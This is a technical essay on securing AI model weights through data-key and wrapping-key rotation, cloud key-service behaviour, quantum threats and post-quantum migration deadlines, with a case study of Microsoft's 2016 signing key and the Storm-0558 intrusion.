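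Training is different because the company keeps writing new checkpoints. If it saved a 2 TB checkpoint every hour in 1 MiB pieces under the same key, it would reach the limit after 94 days. It can avoid this by generating a new data-encryption key for every checkpoint, which also satisfies the suggestion of one key per file. With a new key each time, the company can also number the pieces of a checkpoint and use those numbers as nonces. If it reused the key, the second checkpoint would repeat every nonce from the first.

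NIST is revising SP 800-38D but had no draft text yet when it issued its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) in June. It plans to drop tags shorter than 96 bits and add a wider form of GCM that works on 256-bit blocks, and it asked whether 2^64 messages per key would be enough for that form. Large cloud services have the most to gain, since a service that encrypted a million messages a second under one key would reach today's limit on messages per key in 72 minutes. A weight store encrypts far fewer messages per second.

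### Replacing the wrapping key and the data key

If the cipher never forces a change, the remaining reason to replace a key is that someone may have copied it. The work involved depends on which key the company replaces. As before, D encrypts the weights, K wraps D, and H wraps K. To replace K, the company takes these steps:

1. The HSM generates a new key K′ and wraps it under H.
2. The HSM uses K to unwrap D, then wraps D under K′.
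3. The company stores the newly wrapped keys and checks that a server can still decrypt a piece of the weights.
4. The company destroys K and every copy of D wrapped under it, including those in backups.

Even a store with 10,000 data-encryption keys has only 320 KB of key material, so rewrapping it takes almost no computation. Finding every old copy in the backups takes more effort.

Replacing D means rewriting the weights:

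1. The HSM generates a new key D′ and wraps it under K.
2. A machine reads the file piece by piece, decrypts each piece with D and checks its tag.
3. The machine encrypts the piece under D′ with a new nonce and writes it to a new file.
4. The company tests the new file and switches its servers over to it.
5. The company deletes the old ciphertext and destroys every copy of D, wrapped or not.

Re-encrypting a copy of the model requires reading 2 TB, writing 2 TB, and storing both versions until the last step. At one gigabyte per second, this takes about 33 minutes. Twenty copies would take about 11 hours one after another, but each site can re-encrypt its own copy and needs to receive only the new 32-byte key. The machine that re-encrypts the weights handles them in readable form, so it needs the same protection as a server that runs the model.

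Barker and Barker describe the cost of changing keys as "painfully high" in some cases, such as very large or distributed databases. A finished model is easier to re-encrypt than a database because nobody changes it during re-encryption. Copies on disconnected drives take more work, since someone has to fetch each drive and rewrite or destroy it.

Either kind of replacement can help the company only if a thief has the encrypted file or its key, but not both. The table shows whether the thief can read the weights after each kind of replacement, assuming that H stays secret and the company has destroyed the keys and copies it replaced.

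| Stolen before the change | Stolen after the change | Only K replaced | Only D replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file and D | Nothing | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| D | Current encrypted file | Readable | Safe | Safe |
| K | Current encrypted file and wrapped D | Safe | Readable | Safe |
| Encrypted file and wrapped D | Current K and current wrapped D | Readable | Readable | Safe |

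In the last row, replacing only D fails because the thief uses the unchanged K to unwrap the old copy of D and decrypt the old file. A company that suspects someone has copied its encrypted weights should therefore replace both keys, even if it has no sign that either has leaked.

Replacing both keys regularly also makes a slow theft harder. Under RAND's example of a 50 GB monthly limit on outgoing data, copying 2 TB takes 3.3 years. If the keys never change, the thief can copy all the ciphertext and then steal D, which is too small for any realistic limit on outgoing data to stop. If the company replaces both keys every year, the stolen ciphertext is encrypted under at least four different data-encryption keys. Stealing only the latest key decrypts at most 600 GB, or 30 percent of the file.

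The thief also can't shrink the weights to copy them faster without first decrypting them. An intruder who can steal every new data-encryption key as it appears would still get the whole model. Yearly re-encryption takes little enough effort to be worthwhile against thieves who can reach the stored files but can only rarely reach the keys.

### Automatic rotation in cloud key services

A company that rents storage can let the provider's key service hold K. Such services offer to rotate K automatically, but this does much less than the replacement described above. According to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, automatic rotation in Amazon's service generates new key material every 365 days unless the customer chooses another interval. The service encrypts with the new version and keeps all the old ones to decrypt what they encrypted. Rotation doesn't replace data-encryption keys or re-encrypt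 files, and AWS warns that it won't reduce the harm from a stolen data-encryption key.

Suppose a company stores a model in March 2024, and its key service rotates the wrapping key K every January. An intruder copies the encrypted file and the wrapped D in 2025. In October 2026 the intruder steals an engineer's credential that has permission to decrypt with K. The service has rotated K twice by then, but it still uses the 2024 version to unwrap D and returns D to the intruder. Re-encrypting the weights under a new D wouldn't have protected the stolen file, because the 2024 version of K can still unwrap the old D.

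AWS advises customers against rotating keys in its service unless a regulation, contract or company policy requires it, and states that rotation adds no security because the old versions remain usable. A 2024 AWS post adds that the keys never leave the HSMs in readable form, so a thief is unlikely to copy one, and that the service derives a fresh 256-bit key for every request, which lets one wrapping key handle more than 2^50 requests safely. AWS nevertheless added a choice of rotation intervals from 90 to 2,560 days, because some customers have to show auditors that they rotate keys.

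Google Cloud's *Key rotation* gives the opposite advice for a similar design. It recommends automatic rotation on a regular schedule, such as every 90 days. Google's service also leaves old key versions active until the customer destroys them. Google argues that rotation limits how many messages a thief can read with one stolen version, so in a weight store, a version stolen in 2025 would not open a model first encrypted in 2026. The benefit is narrow because the HSM exists to stop anyone from copying a version, and a thief with a stolen credential can normally use them all.

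Google's better argument is that regular rotation prepares a company for an emergency. A company that has never changed a key may discover during a break-in that some of its software fails when a key changes. But automatic rotation is only partial preparation, because it doesn't test whether the company can operate without the old key version.

Services from the same provider also treat existing data differently after a key rotation. Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation* covers keys that customers control. After a rotation, the Firestore database rewraps its existing data-encryption keys under the new version, but Cloud Storage, the more likely place for a weight file, does not. A Cloud Storage object can't change once written, and it stays tied to the key version that first protected it.

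To end that dependence, the company has to rewrite the file under the current key. AWS likewise requires customers to read and rewrite an object in its S3 storage service to change the object's encryption key. Google's customers can then destroy just the old key version, after checking that nothing still uses it. AWS customers can't delete a single old version of a key that AWS generated, so they have to create a separate wrapping key, rewrite the files under it, and delete the original key with all its versions.

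If a key version may have leaked, Google Cloud advises customers to disable it and revoke access to it as soon as possible. The company then can't read any file that still depends on that version, and a server that restarts can't load its model. A company that already knows which weight files depend on which version can re-encrypt the important ones first and disable the version within hours.

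## Key lengths and the move to quantum-resistant algorithms

NIST's key lifetimes assume that nobody can compute the key. How long a key has to be for that depends on the algorithm. The best known way to attack AES is essentially to try every key, so a 128-bit AES key has a strength of 128 bits. RSA and elliptic-curve keys come in pairs, and an attacker can try to work back from the public half to the private half. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and an elliptic-curve public key is a point computed from a secret number. Mathematicians know faster ways to recover these secrets than guessing, so the keys must be longer for the same strength. Barker and Barker give these equivalents for attacks with ordinary computers:

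| Security strength | AES | RSA | Elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | None | 2,048 bits | 224 bits |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256 bits (such as P-256) |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384 bits (such as P-384) |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more |

When several keys protect the same data, the weakest one sets the strength. If a company encrypts the weights with AES-256 but wraps the data-encryption key under AES-128, the weights have only 128 bits of protection. The same is true if the company uses a 3,072-bit RSA key to send the data-encryption key to a server.

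### Brute force and key lifetime

The ten trillion years that a machine trying 10^18 keys a second would need for a 128-bit key come from a simple division:

$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{18}\ \text{per second}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{20}\ \text{seconds} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{13}\ \text{years}$$

In one year the machine would have about one chance in 11 trillion of finding the key. Replacing the key every six months would halve the chance of finding each key, because the machine could try only half as many possibilities before it expired. Adding one bit to the key length would also halve the chance. Replacing the key daily instead of yearly has the same effect as adding about 8.5 bits, while moving from AES-128 to AES-256 adds 128.

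The actual benefit is smaller than even those few bits. A machine that switches to each new key makes as many guesses in a year as it would against a single unchanged key, so its chance of finding at least one key in use stays the same.

RSA-2048 is weaker, but ordinary computers still can't break it in practice. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) puts the best attack with such computers at about 2^112 operations. At 10^18 operations a second, the attack would take about 165 million years.

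### What a quantum computer changes

In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break both RSA and elliptic curves. To factor a number N, the algorithm takes another number g and uses the remainders when g, g², g³ and so on are divided by N. These remainders repeat every r steps, and r usually reveals the factors. If N is 15 and g is 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so r is 4. Raising g to half of r gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

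An ordinary computer can't practically find r for a 2,048-bit N because the pattern takes too long to repeat. A quantum computer can run the calculation on a combination of all the exponents at once, then measure the result in a way that reveals r. A version of this method recovers the secret number behind an elliptic-curve public key.

Longer keys barely slow this attack. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, counted the error-corrected qubits and the Toffoli gates, the basic operations that take up most of the running time:

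| RSA key | Error-corrected qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 bits | 1,399 | 6.5 billion |
| 3,072 bits | 2,043 | 19 billion |
| 4,096 bits | 2,692 | 40 billion |
| 8,192 bits | 5,261 | 270 billion |

A company can't prepare for quantum computers by choosing a longer RSA key. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 bits makes a quantum attack take only about 42 times as long. For an attack with ordinary computers, going from 2,048 to 7,680 bits multiplies the work by 2^80, or about a trillion trillion.

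AES is much more resistant to quantum attack. Grover's algorithm, the best known quantum method for searching keys, finds an n-bit key in about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^64 for AES-128. The steps must run one after another, and each includes a full AES calculation. Even at one microsecond per step, a very generous assumption, the search would take about 585,000 years. Using M machines speeds up the search only by a factor of √M, so a million machines would still need about 585 years.

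Regenscheid (2026) confirmed in a NIST presentation that the agency will continue to approve symmetric algorithms with at least 128 bits of strength. Żarski and colleagues note that several other agencies recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time. A company that already encrypts its weights with AES-256, as RAND asks from SL2 up, can keep that cipher for those files but needs to replace the public-key algorithms that deliver keys, sign software and prove identity.

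### How large the machine would have to be

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer must combine many of them into each error-corrected, or logical, qubit. In 2019 Gidney and a co-author estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney now estimates that it would take fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. He assumes that one operation in 1,000 fails, that each qubit connects only to its neighbours on a square grid, that a round of error correction takes one microsecond, and that the control system reacts within ten microseconds. Under these assumptions he sees no way to reduce the number of qubits by another factor of ten.

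Breaking an elliptic curve takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in 18 to 23 minutes, under similar hardware assumptions. An attacker could do half of the calculation before seeing the public key and finish 9 to 12 minutes afterward. The estimate is for Bitcoin's curve, but it should apply roughly to P-256, which is the same size. A quantum computer would break P-256 much sooner than RSA-2048, even though P-256 is stronger against ordinary computers.

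Other 2026 estimates of the number of qubits required are far lower because they assume different hardware. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues used the design of their company, Alice & Bob, whose qubits resist bit-flips, one of the two main kinds of error. Oratomic's *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) assumes atoms that the machine can rearrange during the calculation. Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin's cryptography* gives Oratomic's figures for RSA-2048. Heffernan's *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (2026) reports an estimate by IonQ, which builds computers from trapped ions.

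| Key | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting grid |
| RSA-2048 | Oratomic | About 102,000 | About 3 months | Movable atoms |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Superconducting grid |
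| 256-bit curve | Pappalardo and colleagues | 29,588 | About 1 hour | Cat qubits |
| 256-bit curve | Oratomic | 26,000 | A few days | Movable atoms |
| 256-bit curve | IonQ | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | Trapped ions |

The lowest figures depend on hardware that nobody has built. Breaking RSA-2048 with 22,593 cat qubits would require each qubit to go about 100 years without a bit-flip. According to Heffernan, the longest peer-reviewed measurement for a cat qubit with quantum control, which computation requires, is 22 seconds. Alice & Bob's largest error-correction chip has 12 cat qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the attack would need about 45,000 qubits if bit-flips occurred about once an hour. Several estimates also come from people with a commercial interest in the result. The Oratomic paper's nine authors all own shares in the company. *Quantum computers will not be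 that different* (2026), a broader study of possible designs, puts the likely range at a few hundred thousand to a few million physical qubits.

Current machines are much smaller. Google's Willow processor has 105 qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, and Heffernan lists 98 for Quantinuum's Helios and 120 for IBM's Nighthawk r2. IBM's machine would need about 160 times as many qubits to reach the lowest estimate in the table and about 8,000 times as many to reach Gidney's. IonQ aims to reach 20,000 physical qubits by 2028, according to inbitcoinwetrust's *The Quantum Clock Just Jumped Forward* (2026), but this is the company's own target. Google's researchers warn against expecting steady growth, since progress depends on overcoming particular obstacles to scaling. A company that waits for visibly larger machines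 may therefore get little warning.

Researchers keep reducing the resources the attack needs. In an open contest called ECDSA.Fail, more than 100 people cut the product of qubits and Toffoli gates for the attack's main step by 86 percent in about two months, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) splits the attack on a 256-bit curve into 102 shorter runs. The total work rises almost ninefold, but each run is about a quarter of the usual size, so the machine can make errors more often and still succeed.

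Whether a short key lifetime helps depends on the speed of the machine. If an attack takes ten days, a login certificate that lasts one day expires before the attacker can use it. If the attack takes 20 minutes, the attacker can use it for up to 23 hours and 40 minutes. An attacker with a slow machine can also break fewer keys. At Gidney's five days per key, one machine could break about 73 RSA-2048 keys a year, so its owner would probably choose keys that stay valid for years and give access to many systems, such as root keys.

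### The replacement algorithms

In August 2024 NIST published standards for three quantum-resistant algorithms, ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA makes signatures, while ML-KEM lets two machines agree on a secret key. In ML-KEM, the receiver publishes a public key, the sender uses it to produce a random secret and a ciphertext, and the receiver recovers the secret from the ciphertext. Both sides then derive an AES key from the secret.

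Both algorithms hide a secret in a set of equations with small errors. In simplified form, the public key consists of a matrix A and a vector t:

$$t = A s + e \pmod q$$

The secret is s, and e is a list of small random errors. The errors prevent an attacker from solving for s with school algebra, and the best known attacks take exponentially longer as the parameters grow, even on a quantum computer.

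SLH-DSA builds signatures from a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. LMS and XMSS, which NIST approved earlier, also use hash functions and have smaller signatures, but each signature uses up a one-time key, and the signer has to track which keys it has used. If an engineer restores the signing device from an old backup, the device may reuse a key, and anyone who sees both signatures may be able to forge another. LMS and XMSS therefore suit firmware, which a manufacturer signs rarely and on a closely guarded device, but are a poor choice for login tokens, which many servers may sign at the same time.

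The new keys and signatures are larger than the old ones:

| Algorithm | Purpose | Public key | Ciphertext or signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256 | Signatures (current) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| RSA-3072 | Signatures (current) | 384 bytes | 384 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key agreement | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Key agreement | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | Signatures | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
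| ML-DSA-87 | Signatures | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Signatures | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-256s | Signatures | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes |
| LMS, 24-byte hash, height 20 | Firmware signatures | 48 bytes | 1,140 bytes |
| XMSS, 32-byte hash, height 20 | Firmware signatures | 68 bytes | 2,820 bytes |

These sizes hardly matter for the weight files. ML-KEM-768 adds about 2.3 KB to a connection that may carry 2 TB, and one signature can cover an entire model. They matter more for login tokens, because a program sends one with every request. An ML-DSA-65 signature is about 4.4 KB in the text format that tokens use, and many web servers reject request headers above about 8 KB. Żarski and colleagues likewise conclude that organizations can change key agreement now with little overhead, but that authentication is harder to change.

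The new algorithms have had less testing than RSA, and some candidates have failed. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a key-agreement candidate, with an ordinary computer. The designers of HAWK, a signature candidate, withdrew it in July 2026 after a new attack, although it had passed two rounds of NIST's review. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend hybrid schemes during the transition. A hybrid connection combines an elliptic-curve secret and an ML-KEM secret to derive its session key, so an attacker has to break both. Companies also need software that lets them change algorithms quickly if a new one fails.

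### Recorded traffic and forged signatures

A spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer, so the traffic is at risk before anyone builds one. Suppose a company sends weights between two data centres, and the servers use P-256 to agree on an AES-256 session key. The spy records the public values that the servers exchange and the ciphertext that follows. Years later, the spy uses a quantum computer to compute one server's private value from its public one, and so recovers the session key and the weights, even if the company has replaced its keys since the recording.

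If each connection uses fresh keys, the spy has to run the attack once per connection. For a model sent over 100 connections, this takes about 38 hours at 23 minutes each, or well over a year at Gidney's five days for RSA-2048. A better defence is to send the weights still encrypted under the data-encryption key D, as they are in storage, so that the spy finds a second layer of AES-256 inside the first. This works only if D travels separately and under a symmetric key. If the company sends D with RSA or an elliptic curve, the spy can record and decrypt that message too. The encrypted drives that the SL5 draft requires for large transfers avoid the problem as long as no public-key algorithm protects the drive's key.

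A spy who computes a company's signing key in 2035 can use it only against systems that still accept it then. The company can therefore move its signatures to quantum-resistant algorithms later than its key agreement, provided that every system stops accepting the old signing keys before a quantum computer can break them.

However, a forged signature could do more damage than decrypted recordings. The spy could get the company's newest model by forging a firmware signature or an attestation in 2035, whereas decrypting traffic from 2026 gives the spy only a model from 2026.

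### Mosca's inequality and the useful life of weights

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for when to start changing algorithms. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the current keys. The organization is too late if

$$x + y > z$$

Traffic that a spy records just before the migration ends must stay secret for another x years, so the company must finish migrating at least x years before a quantum computer can break the old encryption. Nobody knows when that will happen, so the table uses 2030 and 2035 as examples.

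| Weights must stay secret for | Finish by, if the machine arrives in 2030 | Finish by, if it arrives in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2029 | 2034 |
| 3 years | 2027 | 2032 |
| 10 years | 2020 | 2025 |

A company that starts migrating in 2027 and takes three years would finish in 2030. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 2035, that is soon enough for weights that must stay secret for up to five years. If they must stay secret for ten, a spy could eventually read everything recorded from 2025 until the migration ends.

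The case for a short secrecy period rests on how quickly other models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A 2024 Epoch study using other measures found a lag of about a year. With either lag, a spy who recorded an encrypted model in 2026 and decrypted it in 2035 would get something far weaker than the free models of 2035. The spy would gain much more by using a forged login to steal the weights in 2026.

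That argument works for a model's commercial value, but it has gaps. Epoch compared models that companies had released, so its figures don't cover stronger models that a company keeps for internal use. A general score can also hide differences in particular abilities. If developers of open models remove dangerous biology from the training data, an old stolen model trained on it might still help someone build a weapon, even if newer open models are better at everything else.

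Weights can also reveal how a company builds its models, because they show the architecture and a competitor can study them or train another model on their output. These secrets are probably worth most in the first few years, before rivals discover the same methods or better ones. Private data may need protection for longer. For example, a model trained on medical records may have memorized some of them, and the patients will still want privacy in 2035.

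For most commercial models, three to five years seems a reasonable estimate of how long the weights must stay secret. Dangerous capabilities and private data justify ten years or more. Because ML-KEM adds so little overhead, the company can switch the connections that carry weights to hybrid key agreement now, before it settles on an estimate. It can then use the estimate to decide how urgently to replace the systems that can't switch.

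### Official deadlines

NIST IR 8547 proposes dates for U.S. federal agencies to move to quantum-resistant algorithms. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still lists the document, dated November 2024, as a draft. According to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*, agencies would have to treat public-key algorithms with 112 bits of strength, such as RSA-2048, as deprecated after 2030, meaning they could still use them but should be moving away. After 2035, they could no longer use RSA or elliptic curves at any key length. NIST expects high-risk systems to move much earlier than 2035.

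NIST's SP 800-131A sets the approval status of each algorithm and key length. Barker and Barker took the dates out of their own draft and refer readers to SP 800-131A instead. They note, for example, that it allows the old hash function SHA-1 for new protection only through 2030. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, a White House memorandum, OMB M-26-15, directs federal agencies to plan around IR 8547 and complete the move to quantum-resistant algorithms by 2035.

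The US National Security Agency is stricter about systems that handle national security information. Its CNSA 2.0 list, first published in 2022, requires AES-256, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, and allows LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set its own dates for moving to quantum-resistant algorithms in March 2025. None of these rules binds an AI company in its own data centres, but suppliers that sell to governments must follow them, and those suppliers also make the company's HSMs and network equipment.

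| Organization | Earlier dates | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, IR 8547 draft | After 2030: agencies move away from 112-bit keys | After 2035: no RSA or elliptic curves |
| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | 2027: new purchases comply; 2030: firmware signing; 2033: cloud services | 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | 2028: inventory and plan; 2031: most important systems | 2035 |
| Google | None given | 2029 |
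| Microsoft, plan of August 2025 | 2029: early adoption | 2033 |

Google set its 2029 target in March 2026, when its researchers published their elliptic-curve estimate, according to The Block. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports NIST's dates because he prefers security that doesn't depend on slow progress. For weights that must stay secret for three years, finishing the move in 2035 is safe only if no such computer arrives before 2038. An AI company should therefore treat 2035 as the date for its last and least important systems and aim for 2030 or earlier on connections that carry weights.

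### Keys that nobody can replace

Barker and Barker require federal agencies to choose algorithms and key sizes that should remain secure for a system's entire life, or to make sure they can change them easily. A company can usually change them in software, but not for the keys that the SL5 draft puts into accelerator fuses, so the manufacturer has to choose an algorithm that will stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. If engineers start designing an accelerator in 2027, data centres might install it in 2030 and run it until 2036. The algorithm would then have to remain secure for nine years, past the final migration dates set by NIST, the NSA and the UK.

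Moving from P-256 to P-384 wouldn't be enough to protect against quantum computers. It adds 64 bits of strength against ordinary computers, but the method that Babbush and colleagues describe needs about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of the curve's size, so breaking the larger curve would take about 1,700 logical qubits instead of about 1,200. An attacker who could build the smaller machine could probably build the larger one before long.

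The chip needs a public key to check its firmware. A 2,592-byte ML-DSA-87 public key would take up a lot of fuse space, but the manufacturer can store a 48-byte fingerprint of the key in the chip and send the full key with each firmware update. The chip checks the key against the fingerprint, then uses the key to check the signature. The program that makes these checks is also permanent, because it runs before any update can load, so the manufacturer has to build the quantum-resistant algorithm into the chip from the start. It could also require a second signature from a different algorithm, so that a mathematical discovery that breaks one algorithm wouldn't let an attacker install firmware.

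An LMS key of height h can make at most 2^h signatures. A manufacturer that signs one update a week for each of ten products over 15 years needs 7,800 signatures. A key of height 10 would run out after 1,024 signatures, or about two years, while a key of height 15 allows 32,768. For manufacturers that don't want to track one-time keys, NIST released a draft in April 2026 with additional versions of SLH-DSA for uses that need only a limited number of signatures.

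The private key that signs attestations needs the same care. An attacker with a quantum computer could derive it from the openly available public key, without opening the chip, and then forge attestations. Storage space is less of a problem here, because a chip can regenerate an entire ML-DSA private key from a 32-byte seed stored in fuses. If a company buys accelerators that can use only elliptic curves, it should plan to stop sending them valuable weights before a quantum computer arrives, even if the chips still work.

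## Microsoft's 2016 signing key and the Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a Microsoft signing key made in 2016 to forge login tokens and read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 and now calls it Antique Typhoon. The fullest account of the intrusion is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a government panel, interviewed 20 organizations and links the group to the Chinese state.

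Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 theories of how the group obtained the key. One was that the group used a quantum computer to calculate the private key from the public key. The investigators had confirmed none of the theories when the board finished its review, but it seems far more likely that the group obtained a copy of the key than that it calculated it.

The dates below come from the board's account and three other sources. Two are Microsoft posts from 2023, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* and *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access*. The third is *Compromised Microsoft Key*, in which the cloud security company Wiz traced the key's certificate.

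| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 5, 2016 | Microsoft issues the key's certificate |
| September 2018 | Microsoft starts publishing consumer and enterprise public keys through one shared service |
| March 2021 | Microsoft plans to retire the key but delays |
| April 4, 2021 | The certificate expires |
| 2021 | Microsoft stops rotating consumer signing keys after an outage |
| April to August 2021 | Storm-0558 has access to Microsoft's corporate network |
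| 2022 | Microsoft's mail systems start using the shared key service |
| May 15, 2023 | First known access to victims' email |
| June 16, 2023 | The State Department alerts Microsoft |
| June 26, 2023 | Microsoft finds that the 2016 key signed the intruders' tokens |
| June 27 to July 3, 2023 | Microsoft blocks and replaces the key |

The board also says Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, two days before Microsoft identified it, so the later dates Microsoft gives are more plausible.

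The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared this log with normal activity, and on June 16 the rule raised several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day. The Commerce Department had no such licence and learned from Microsoft a week later that it had also been breached.

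### How a signing key replaces a password

When someone logs in, the identity service checks their password and any second factor. It then writes a token that names the user, the service they want and an expiry time, and signs it with a private key. An email server that receives the token looks up the matching public key on a published list and checks the signature.

The 2016 key was an RSA key. Its public half consists of a large number N and an exponent e, and its private half is an exponent d. If h is a number computed from the token's text, the signature s and the server's check are

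$$s = h^d \bmod N, \qquad s^e \bmod N = h$$

Changing the text changes h, and finding an s that passes the check for the new h requires d. A correct signature therefore proves that someone with d signed the token, but not that anyone logged in.

A thief who has d can write a token with a victim's name on it and sign it on their own computer. The server doesn't ask for a password or second factor, because the identity service is supposed to have checked them already. Changing the victim's password doesn't stop the thief. Wiz notes that forging also leaves no trace in the identity service's records, so customers could look for it only in each application's logs.

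A thief with a stolen bearer token can use one account until the token expires, but a thief with the signing key can create new tokens for any account the key covers, for as long as servers trust the key's public half.

### Why rotation stopped

Microsoft had automated key rotation for its enterprise login system but still changed the keys of its older consumer system infrequently and by hand. In 2021 it stopped changing them after a major cloud outage that the Cyber Safety Review Board links to the manual process. Nothing alerted the responsible teams to a key's age. By June 2023 the 2016 key was more than seven years old, while NIST suggests using a private signature key for one to three years.

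The board doesn't describe what went wrong in the outage, but a change of signing key can easily lock users out. The operator has to do five things in order:

1. Add the new public key to the published list.
2. Wait until every server that checks tokens has fetched it.
3. Start signing with the new private key.
4. Wait until the last token signed with the old key has expired.
5. Remove the old public key from the list and destroy the private key.

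If a service starts signing with a new key before every server has the matching public key, the servers without it will reject valid users. Removing the old public key too soon has the same effect. Leaving the old key in place causes no visible problem, so a team that has just had an outage has a strong incentive not to remove it.

Automation reduces this risk because software can check that each step is complete before starting the next. Microsoft advises applications to refresh their copy of the list at least once a day. If they do, and tokens last no more than a day, a key change takes about two days, short enough to repeat every month. Even without automation, a daily check for expired certificates on the list would have flagged the 2016 key for more than two years before the first known forged token.

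### The other failures

Microsoft described the stolen key as "inactive", but Wiz compared archived copies of the list of trusted keys and found that the key's public half stayed on it until some time between June 27 and July 5, 2023. Feisty Duck's *Microsoft's Compromised Private Key* notes that nobody has clearly explained why a key with an expired certificate still worked. Perhaps the servers checked only that the key was on the list and ignored the dates on its certificate. To prevent this, the list should drop each key automatically when it expires, and servers should reject expired keys themselves. Wiz also warned that any application with its own saved copy of the list might still trust the key after Microsoft removed it.

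An alert for tokens signed with retired keys could also have caught the intruders in May 2023. If Microsoft's own systems had stopped using the 2016 key, any new token signed with it was a forgery. Microsoft used this fact to trace the intruders in June.

**A consumer key opened enterprise accounts.** The 2016 key was meant only for personal accounts such as Outlook.com. After Microsoft put consumer and enterprise keys into a shared service in 2018, each application had to check that a token's key belonged to the right kind of account. Microsoft documented this requirement, but its software library checked only the signature. Microsoft later explained that its mail developers assumed the library checked everything when they moved to the shared service in 2022. A server that trusted only enterprise keys would have protected the government mailboxes. The board concludes that without this validation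 error the intrusion would not have affected any enterprise customer, though personal accounts would still have been exposed.

**The private key probably left its protected environment.** In September 2023, Microsoft described how the theft likely happened. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, that accidentally included the key. Staff then moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account.

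Microsoft realized soon afterwards that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key. It told the board this in November 2023 but didn't correct the post until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Its leading theory is still that a mistake let the key leave the signing environment and that the group found it through the engineer's account. An HSM would have kept the key out of ordinary memory, and so out of any dump, though an intruder with continued access might still have used it to sign tokens.

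Microsoft hadn't kept logs that could show when or how the group stole the key. Most customers lacked the mailbox log, and Microsoft couldn't supply past records to those who had not paid for it. The intrusion may have started before May 15, because Microsoft based that date on logs that it normally kept for 30 days. If Microsoft had kept logs longer, it could have learned which other keys the group took and whether the route was still open, though this wouldn't have stopped the theft.

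### Would rotation have prevented the intrusion?

The board says that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it or set up alerts for old keys. That is true if Microsoft had also removed the old public key. Even then, rotation might not have prevented the intrusion, because a thief might have stolen a newer key in the same way.

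Suppose Microsoft had replaced the key every April 5, or every second April 5, starting in 2016, and that servers rejected each old key from that day. Whether a stolen key still worked on May 15, 2023 would then depend on the date of the theft:

| Date of theft | One-year key expires | Two-year key expires | Works on May 15, 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2021 | April 5, 2022 | April 5, 2022 | Neither |
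| June 1, 2022 | April 5, 2023 | April 5, 2024 | Only the two-year key |
| May 1, 2023 | April 5, 2024 | April 5, 2024 | Both |

A different replacement date could change these results. Whatever the date, a one-year key life is certain to work only if the key was stolen before May 15, 2022, and a two-year life only if it was stolen before May 15, 2021. In both cases, the thief must also have lost access to newer keys.

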